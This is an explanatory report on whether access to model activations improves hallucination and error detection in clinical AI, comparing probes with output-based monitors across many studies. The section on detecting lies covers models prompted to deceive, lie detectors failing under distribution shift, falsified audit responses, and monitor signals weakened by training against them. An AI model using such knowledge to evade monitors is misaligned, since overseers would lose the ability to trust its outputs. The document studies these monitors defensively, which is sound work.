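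Fazla and colleagues deliberately produced confident errors by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply because the models kept choosing wrong options, but their measured uncertainty hardly rose. Summarising a patient's records poses a similar problem when they mention no allergies, since the right answer is that there is nothing to list. Still, high uncertainty about the original question helped predict which answers would be wrong after the change.

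### How far to trust the 19.5 points

In the endoscopy benchmark, an automatic grader called GREEN scored each of the models' answers from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. No clinician judged the answers, and GREEN was designed for radiology reports. Lawal and colleagues counted any score below 1 as a hallucination, so an imprecise but clinically acceptable answer could count as an error. ReXTrust was also both trained and tested on GREEN's labels, so it could have learned the grader's biases along with the models' mistakes.

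ReXTrust also had the advantage of training on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, taken from other images in the same dataset. The eight methods it was compared with had no training on the dataset, and even a few labelled cases might have helped them. For example, RadFlag's AUROC on MedGemma-4B was 0.370, so reversing its scores would have given 0.630, higher than any of the eight achieved on that model.

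Asking 12 questions per image creates another problem, because a trained probe can score well by recognising the kinds of question a model usually gets wrong, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, show how large this effect can be. They asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to interpret 856 chest X-rays with three kinds of prompt. The number of characters in an output predicted whether it contained an invented or missing finding with an AUROC of 0.78 overall, and 0.90 for Gemini 3 Flash.

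But length partly reflected the type of prompt. Requests for a diagnosis produced longer outputs with more errors than questions about a single finding did. Among the single-finding questions alone, length had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Lawal and colleagues do not break down their results by question, so it is hard to know how much of ReXTrust's score has a similar explanation. They also did not compare ReXTrust with answer length.

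The five models are also open and fairly small, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, and they got 44% to 77% of the questions wrong by GREEN's standard. A hospital would not use a summariser that unreliable. A better model would make fewer errors, and those it did make might be harder to detect.

### Chest X-ray reports

Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) originally developed the detector, ReXTrust, for chest X-ray reports, which resemble a hospital summary more than three-word answers do. They split reports written by a model called MedVersa into single claims, such as "There is pneumonia". GPT-4o then compared each claim with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. A claim counted as a hallucination if the radiologist's report supported it only partly or not at all. The researchers trained ReXTrust on reports for 231 patients and tested it on reports for 58 others.

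| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust and RadFlag combined | Activations and repeated samples | 0.882 |
| ReXTrust | Activations, with training on labelled claims | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust without its attention mechanism | The same, scoring each token separately | 0.868 |
| RadFlag | Repeated samples | 0.800 |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.736 |
| EigenScore | Activations from repeated samples, without training on labelled claims | 0.603 |

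On X-ray reports, the probe led the best output-based method by 7.5 points, much less than its average lead in endoscopy. The lead was smaller mainly because RadFlag scored 0.80, compared with an average of 0.46 in endoscopy. RadFlag probably improved because longer text has more places where samples can contradict each other. The 7.5-point lead is more relevant to a hospital that wants to check summaries, although it comes from one model and an older study.

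EigenScore also reads activations, but it did worse than token entropy, which needs only the token probabilities. ReXTrust benefited from combining activations with labelled errors. The design of its probe mattered much less, since removing the attention mechanism lowered its score by less than one point. A rule that only required vendors to give device makers activations might therefore provide little benefit until hospitals supplied examples of real mistakes.

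ReXTrust did slightly better on clinically significant claims, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its performance varied a lot between conditions. Hardy and colleagues measured performance on each condition with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right. Even among the claims on which ReXTrust was most confident, F1 was 0.91 for pneumonia but 0.62 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.58 for tubes. The weak result for pneumothorax matters because a falsely reported one can lead to unnecessary emergency treatment.

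Probes also make confident mistakes. One MedVersa report included a finding of no definite consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material). The radiologist's report did not support this finding, but ReXTrust put the risk that it was a hallucination at only 0.08.

### Exam questions and token probabilities

Several studies use written medical questions, which avoid the difficulty of interpreting images. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks each step of a model's written reasoning for factual errors. Its probe, PULSE, measures how sharply activations change in direction and size from one layer to the next, because the researchers had found these changes to be more erratic in steps with errors.

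On 300 questions not used to train the probe, its AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best output-based measure, token entropy, scored 0.63 and 0.54. An older score that also tracks changes between layers, but needs no labelled errors, reached 0.66 and 0.60. Activations can therefore offer a small advantage even without training, though they did not in the X-ray study.

At its default threshold, PULSE caught 86% of the wrong steps on the Qwen model, and about half of its warnings were false alarms. That would be too many false alarms for a doctor to check, but here each warning only made the system look up evidence and rewrite the step. Compared with looking up evidence after every step, this took 72% fewer searches, and the final answers were about as accurate.

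Token probabilities did much better in a study of larger models. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers recorded the probability of the letter each model chose and asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the letter's probability had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. For Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, the figures were 0.71 and 0.51. In general, the more accurate a model was, the better its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

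*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested probes on three open Qwen3 models using the same question bank. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.51 on the model with 0.6 billion weights, 0.70 on the 8-billion-weight model and 0.74 on the 32-billion-weight model. An improved probe scored 0.84 on the largest model. These results show that a simple number from GPT-4o's interface can match a carefully built probe on a good open model. They don't establish whether activations or token probabilities work better, because the answers came from different models.

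The improved probe also requires more than permission to read activations, because it inserts extra lists of numbers into the model's input. A vendor would have to compute the gradients needed to train them. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained both kinds of probe on trivia and maths instead of medical questions, the probes scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the medical questions, close to guessing.

Multiple-choice questions favour token probabilities, because the whole answer is one letter and the uncertainty about wording that affects summaries doesn't arise.

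Even an AUROC of 0.87 may not be accurate enough for use on a hospital ward. At the threshold that Bentegeac and colleagues judged best, GPT-4o's token probability flagged 87% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones. If a monitor had the same rates on 10,000 summary sentences, 150 of them hallucinated, it would catch about 130 errors and raise nearly 2,070 false alarms, so only about one warning in 17 would be correct. ReXTrust's AUROC is only slightly higher, and neither of the studies that tested it reports how many errors it catches at a high specificity, such as 99%.

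Linear probes can give low scores to correct negative statements and high scores to plausible errors. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes a correct answer which stated that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent". The probe scored it 0.000, or certainly wrong. Another answer attributed a patient's hand pain to an immune attack on the cartilage, and the probe scored it as certainly correct. That explanation would be plausible for rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. This weakness could be a particular problem for allergies, because a monitor that gives low scores to negative statements could flag "no known drug allergies" and let a plausible but invented statement through.

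### Commercial models and patients

Research on commercial models in medicine has mostly studied their outputs. Bentegeac and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Wang and Li tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Fazla and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-Mini, all without using activations. The comparisons that included a probe used open or research models, so there is no direct evidence on how much activations would add to output-based measures for the models that hospitals are most likely to rent.

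Vendors do not always provide even token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither interface returned these probabilities in 2024, when they ran the study. Requiring vendors to return them would demand much less than requiring access to activations. On the exam questions, token probabilities would have given hospitals a far better warning of errors than the model's stated confidence.

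Activations may be more useful for problems that don't show up as doubt about an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a probe to recognise medical questions that leave out essential details, such as whether someone can take ibuprofen for pain, with no information about the person or the pain. The probe beat other uncertainty measures on four open models. It works before the model writes anything, so the software can ask for the missing details first. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, found that descriptions of a model's activations revealed deliberate tampering with medical inputs more often than its answers did.

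None of these studies measured patient outcomes. They used exam questions, archived images and old records, and compared the models' answers with reference answers or existing reports. A detector with a higher AUROC might prevent more harm, but only if its warnings reach someone who has time to act on them and are right often enough that the person doesn't start ignoring them.

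## Does the advantage survive fair comparisons and new conditions?

In most of the medical tests, the probe could read activations and had learned from labelled errors, while its rivals had neither advantage. Only access to activations depends on the vendor. A hospital with labelled errors could instead train a monitor on text and token probabilities, so the case for requiring access depends on how much of the probe's lead would remain if both monitors had the same labels. Researchers also tend to test probes on the same kind of data they trained them on, and a hospital's records are unlikely to match any benchmark.

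### Labels or access

Suppose that token entropy, which needs no training, detects invented allergies with an AUROC of 0.65, while a probe trained on 2,000 labelled summaries scores 0.85, a lead of 20 points. If a classifier trained on the same summaries, using only text and token probabilities, scores 0.80, then access to activations accounts for 5 points of that lead and training on the labels for the other 15. The endoscopy benchmark included no such classifier, so its results can't show how much of the average lead of 19.5 points came from access.

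Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, made both kinds of comparison. They trained probes on four open models to recognise whether a user's request calls for outside information, a calculation, or an action such as booking a flight. After training on 1,600 labelled queries, the probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test queries. The same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the queries themselves, but the comparison was uneven because their prompt included only four examples.

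The researchers also trained text classifiers on the same 1,600 queries. The probes still outperformed them by 20 to 24 percentage points on 220 queries with misleading wording. For example, one query asks for the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" but already states that number, so answering it requires no lookup. This is better evidence for access, although it concerns users' requests rather than models' errors, and the text classifiers were fairly simple.

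For errors, the cleanest test is to build the best monitor possible from outputs, add activations, and measure the improvement:

gain = AUROC(outputs and activations) − AUROC(outputs alone)

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested whether adding activations to a baseline improved error detection on cybersecurity questions for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline combined the answer, its length and format, the full text, the prompt, and signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a number that didn't exist. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's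 gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline could also use the model's whole response.

When Li and colleagues tested the probes alone, the probes did better on the first task than on the second, yet they added less on the first. The catalogue number alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98, so activations could add almost nothing. The AUROC was that high partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data. A hospital can therefore learn little from a probe's score alone about what it would gain from access.

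Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, got a similar result with physics problems. They changed a detail that had no bearing on the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and measured whether the model's confidence in the right answer dropped. A probe predicted which problems would cause a large drop, with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier using token entropy and the same labels scored 0.727. With only 135 groups of problems, the difference could easily be chance.

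Checking a model's outputs sometimes works better than probing its activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with measures of output confidence, and the confidence measures detected hallucinations better on every model with more than 410 million weights. However, the probes could raise a warning before the model had written anything.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) gives the most practical method for a hospital that has labelled examples but no access to activations. After each answer, software asks the model about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and records the probability of a "yes" to each. A simple classifier learns from the labelled examples which patterns of replies go with wrong answers. If the vendor doesn't return token probabilities, the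 software can ask each question several times and count the yeses. On open-ended questions, this method often beat a classifier trained on the model's activations. The models tested are now old (the newest was GPT-4o-mini), and 50 extra questions per answer would mean a lot of extra queries on a busy ward, but the software can ask them all at once.

When methods with and without access to activations both had labels, activations improved the detection of wrong answers by zero to six points. This gain is much smaller than in the endoscopy benchmark, but these tests used general or technical questions and mostly small models.

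Equal labels don't make a comparison fair if the benchmark reveals the answer. For the medical benchmark MedHallu, GPT-4 was given the reference answer in its prompt and wrote pairs of answers, one of them hallucinated. *PARALLAX* (2026) concluded that one method's activation signal on these pairs tracked agreement in surface wording, not hallucination. Such a method could score well on the benchmark but be useless on summaries that a model writes in ordinary use.

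### Trading access against data

Access, labels and computing power can also substitute for one another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the extent of this substitution by varying all three together. At the lowest level of access, their auditor sees only the model's answer. Higher levels add the raw scores or token probabilities behind the answer, and then layers of activations, working back from the output towards the input. At each level, they varied the number of queries or labelled examples and the size of the probe that the auditor could train, and they ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

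| | Fairness gap | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations |
| Numbers in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mostly to one layer |

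The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

If a model gave men an average risk of 0.30 and women 0.22, the gap would be 0.08. More access reduced the error in the estimate of this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them needs little else. A hospital would not need the vendor's activations to find out whether a model treats two groups of patients differently.

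In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query and returns the model's response to a different one. A vendor might do this during an audit to hide how its model handles difficult cases. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes with the opposite yes-or-no answer but about the same model confidence, which made the false response look plausible.

An auditor who received only the yes or no had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of how much data or computing power was available. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input helps because it retains details of the query that later layers lose. The total is only about 0.69, but the average includes auditors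 with a single query per model. More data helped up to about 100 queries.

This is the clearest case for access in the study, but a score from a monitoring hook would not be enough. The auditor would need the activations themselves, because a vendor willing to falsify a response could also falsify a score. The vendor could try to falsify activations too, though Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing several layers of consistent numbers is harder than changing one answer. Both tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the figures are a poor guide to what an auditor would achieve on a large language model.

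### Detecting lies

The third task did use large language models. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe then has to decide whether the reply is a lie. These are the average AUROCs over the four models, using the largest probe:

| What the probe receives | 100 labelled conversations | 3,000 labelled conversations |
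|---|---|---|
| Words of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus a summary of token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Averaged over all amounts of data, the first layer of activations added 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. So if a vendor had to provide activations for this purpose, one layer would be nearly as useful as six. The first layer also helped much more when labels were scarce, adding 0.20 with 100 conversations but 0.08 with 3,000.

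Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing activations. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and token probabilities scored 0.90 on average, while an auditor with 100 conversations and activations from one layer scored 0.92. The results varied widely between models. The auditor with more data did better on Mistral's model (0.88 against 0.85), and both scored 0.93 on Google's Gemma. The auditor with activations did slightly better on Meta's Llama and much better on Alibaba's Qwen (0.98 against 0.88). A regulator who tested only Gemma would therefore have reached a different view of access from one who tested only Qwen.

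The table probably overstates the value of activations for a hospital. Goyal and colleagues gave the probe only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply, which doesn't preserve their order. In one example, a model asked whether Bishkek is a city replies that it is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A second language model could detect that lie from the text alone, because the reply contradicts basic geography. The 0.86 is therefore a low estimate of how well lies can be detected from text.

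The activations also came from a model whose prompt included an instruction to deceive. The probe did not receive that instruction, but the activations could contain traces of it, and a probe could score well by detecting those traces instead of the lie itself. A hospital's model that invents an allergy has no such instruction in its prompt. The researchers also used only statements that each model normally got right, so the model had given the correct answer elsewhere. A model that misreads a mother's allergy as the patient's may never have computed the right answer.

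Other studies of deception support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Goyal and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, which found that monitors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without it.

In an auditing game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team that could only use the model through an interface did not. The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so the game, which people sometimes cite as evidence for deep access, doesn't show how much the weights contributed and shows even less about activations alone.

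### When the data changes

The conversations about true and false statements came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models that Kretschmar and colleagues assembled. The collection also includes several other kinds of lie, and Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on three of them without further training. In the first, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, the model gives such a user the wrong option on a multiple-choice question. In the third, it describes its own character falsely.

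With all the data and layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. For Llama, the score was 0.81 on false self-descriptions but only 0.49 on wrong options. This is a severe case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on.

More access still helped with some of the new lies. On Qwen's denials of knowledge, the AUROC rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with every layer. But on wrong options, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did best with token probabilities, at 0.57 and 0.56, and adding activations lowered the scores to 0.49 and 0.47. When Goyal and colleagues increased the training data from 100 conversations to 3,000, the average score of the probes with every layer fell from 0.695 to 0.668 on new lies, even as it rose on familiar ones. The probes probably overfit,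 learning more details peculiar to one kind of lie as they were trained on more examples of it. Liars' Bench had already found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, especially where nothing in the conversation reveals the lie.

Probes for ordinary errors have the same problem. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, using five open models and questions on trivia, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.87 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.62 on the others. The paper's main text gives 0.74 for the second figure, which conflicts with the detailed results in its appendix, but the drop is large either way. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes did even worse on medical questions after training on other subjects.

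Ostmeier and colleagues also tested an internal measure that needs no training. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. For each token, a head divides its attention into shares p_j that add up to 1, and the measure is

spread = 1 − Σ p_j².

The spread is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 0.95 if it is divided evenly among 20 tokens. The researchers theorize that training tends to make useful attention patterns concentrated, so a high average spread suggests that the answer relies on something the model has not learned well.

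The average attention spread had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. On medical exam questions the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Neither measure used labels, so this comparison is also fair, and the internal signal did better. It did worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored only 0.54 and token entropy scored 0.72. Still, a measure that involves no training can't overfit, which makes it attractive for a hospital whose patients differ from those in any dataset. To use it, the hospital would need attention shares from the vendor, or at least their average spread.

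A signal in the activations can also weaken if a developer trains the model against the monitor that reads it, because this training favours whatever the monitor fails to flag.

### Outside checks in clinical tests

Two clinical studies from November 2026 suggest how much a hospital or regulator can do without internal signals. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. The models used 25 facts about each patient to predict either death alone or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as age or blood pressure.

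OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could make up patients and read the predicted risk, but could not examine the model itself. In the 72 runs on the 24 models with a planted flaw, it found the flaw 69 times and listed it first in 68 of those. The three failures were all on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to look for, and GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same three kinds, so the study doesn't show whether the script or GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected problem.

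GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but very small irregularities, though 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor listed an average of 17 problems per run on an unaltered model. A regulator would have to check the auditor's reports before acting on them, but could do this with further queries.

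Liu and Yang tested whether giving an auditor the weights of two neural networks would help it describe them. With the weights, the auditor's description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. The weights added almost nothing, but a model with 25 inputs is unusually easy to study from outside, because an auditor can test it on thousands of made-up patients in minutes. Nobody could do the same for a language model that reads several hundred pages of free text.

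The other study is closer to hospital work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether language models could spot mistakes by AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated record system. Ghafouri took correct runs and inserted one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. This produced 416 faulty runs. Six open models then acted as judges, and Ghafouri scored them on

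discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged.

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Judges that received only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. They did better when they could also read the agent's actions, and their score rose by another 0.39 when Ghafouri added the record system's responses. They scored 0.75 with everything, including the agent's written reasoning, but the reasoning didn't improve the overall score and made them less likely to notice misreported values. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing.

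A program that applied fixed rules to the full record caught 71% of the errors, and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, because each method caught errors the other missed. For instance, the judges' vote caught all the wrong clinical codes, none of which the program caught.

The penicillin line most resembles what Ghafouri calls a hallucinated observation, in which the agent reports a value that contradicts the record. The judges found this kind of error the hardest to detect, and their majority vote caught only 35% of these errors. The program caught 70%, but it could compare specific values in structured data, and an allergy recorded in a doctor's free-text notes would be harder to check. False alarms would also be a problem. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right.

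Ghafouri did not test a probe, so activations might still catch many of the misreported values that the judges missed. But the patient's record, which the hospital already has, helped the judges most.

### When access is worth more than data

Access is most valuable when labelled errors are scarce, as they are in medicine. About half of Goyal and colleagues' conversations involved lies, so their auditor with 100 conversations had around 50 examples, and their auditor with 3,000 had around 1,500. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in clinical notes. At that rate, clinicians would have to read about 3,400 sentences to find 50 examples and about 102,000 to find 1,500. If activations reduced the number of labels needed for medical errors as much as they did for lies, one layer of activations could spare a hospital from labelling nearly 100,000 sentences. This is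 far from certain, because a text monitor that could compare the summary with the record might need far fewer labels than one that only counts words.

No amount of data will help when the outputs contain no trace of the problem, as when a model gives a plausible response to the wrong query. The same could be true of a confident misreading that the model repeats in every sample, unless somebody checks it against the record.

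More data is enough to answer questions about a model's average behaviour, such as whether it underestimates the risk for older patients or favours one group over another. It may also be enough for detecting errors if a vendor already returns token probabilities and several hospitals can pool their labels.

A hospital whose records differ from the training data cannot rely on access to activations or on more examples from elsewhere. It would need labelled errors from its own wards, if only to check whether the monitor still works there.

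## Can a warning from inside the model prevent harm?

Annie's false diagnosis of diabetes went into a London man's record even though a staff member had noticed the mistake. Detecting an error prevents harm only if software then corrects it or a person acts on the warning in time. Most research on probes stops at detection, and attempts to go further have had mixed results.

### A triage test with 400 cases

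*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and correction together. In a triage task, the open model Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether each of 400 patient messages or case descriptions contained a hazard that someone needed to act on. Three physicians had agreed that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

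The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations at each of the model's 28 layers. The best probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model had nearly all the information it needed but often failed to act on it, and called this a "knowledge-action gap". If they are right, changing the activations might get the model to flag the hazards it had missed.

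They tried four ways of doing this. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to turn up the 20 features most associated with hazards in Qwen. The remaining two, activation patching and "truthfulness" steering, both pushed Qwen's activations towards those of the hazards it had caught:

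new activation = old activation + α (m_caught − m_missed) / |m_caught − m_missed|

Here m_caught and m_missed are the average activations for caught and missed hazards, and α is the strength of the push. The two methods applied the push at neighbouring layers, so they are closer to two versions of one method than to independent tests.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards broken | Net gain |
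|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, hazard features turned up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, truthfulness steering, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
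| Qwen, truthfulness steering, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Switching off random concepts in Steerling fixed more hazards than switching off the relevant ones, so the concepts gave no useful control. The best result, from strong steering, would raise Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56%. That may overstate the benefit, because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. They also did not count how many harmless cases the altered model began to flag, so a change that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everyone would have looked like a complete success.

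The sparse autoencoder was unlikely to work, because the researchers trained it on fewer than four tokens for each feature it could learn. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers cancelled out the changes it made. But no output changed, even when they doubled the strength of the changes, so it's also possible that the software never applied them properly.

### Checking the 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues calculated a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity of 45.1% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These are different quantities, and an AUROC of 0.982 doesn't mean that the probe catches 98.2% of hazards.

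Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it got 15 wrong. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap in sensitivity is therefore at least 44 points and is not a result of the faulty subtraction.

A larger problem is how the researchers scored Qwen's answers. Their software counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained a listed phrase, such as "call your doctor", so it could miss an answer that told staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 73%, which cuts the minimum gap to about 17 points. It also reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors that the researchers tried to correct may not have been errors. Basu and colleagues argue that the original software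 didn't bias the comparison because it treated altered and unaltered answers alike, but no method could have corrected answers that were already right.

The probe's score has its own problem. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A classifier that knew no medicine and only recognised the physician's writing would have an AUROC of

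(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83.

It would also classify 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen under the original reading of its answers. The probe did better than that, so it probably detected something about the content too. But its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where activations reflect little beyond the individual words. A classifier trained on the text alone might have done as well, but Basu and colleagues did not train one.

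The probe learned to recognise hazards rather than the model's errors, which makes it a second triage system. It could still reveal an error when it disagreed with the model's answer, but so could a separate model that read the same message. Only 12 of the hazards came from real messages. Qwen caught three of them, and the study reports no separate result for the probe on those messages.

These objections don't rule out Basu and colleagues' most practical suggestion, which is to use a probe as an independent alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person and leaves the model's answer unchanged. It would be useful even if nobody could correct the model from inside, provided that it outperformed a text classifier and its false alarms didn't overwhelm the staff.

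### Changing the answer

Other attempts at correction have done no better. *Detection Without Correction* pushed activations along a probe's direction in seven models, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one. In a more careful test on medical answers, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) derived the directions from one set of examples, tried them on another and used random directions as a control. The changes to activations did not reduce hallucinations.

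Basu and colleagues thought that changing several layers at once might help. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an experiment that changed up to five layers of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 medical exam questions, again without correcting the model's failures. A probe finds a direction in which the activations for correct and incorrect answers differ, but that difference may be a side effect of the error, in which case changing it would not correct the error.

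All of these studies used small models and fairly simple changes, so a better method may still work. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) is somewhat encouraging because its participants corrected an image model by adjusting its components, often in one to three attempts. However, the mistakes were easy to see (one came from misleading text placed over a picture), so participants could tell at once whether a change had worked. A doctor would have to open the patient's record to tell whether software was right to delete an allergy.

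Correcting a model from inside also requires far more access than monitoring it, because someone has to alter the model's activations while it runs. The evidence so far doesn't justify requiring vendors to allow that in hospitals.

A warning can instead make the model try again. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes three ways to do this when a probe detects a likely error partway through an answer. The software can tell the model to recheck its work, regenerate the previous step, or sample several continuations and keep the one whose activations look least like an error. It intervenes at most three times per answer to limit the extra computation.

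Trying again probably wouldn't help with the mother's allergy, because the model misreads it every time. Choosing the continuation with the best probe score also favours errors the probe can't detect. Looking up evidence after a warning, as the PULSE system does, is safer because it adds new information.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

If software can't correct the error, a person has to, and doctors often accept wrong advice from a computer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.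 Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. A summariser that is nearly always right would give doctors the same reason.

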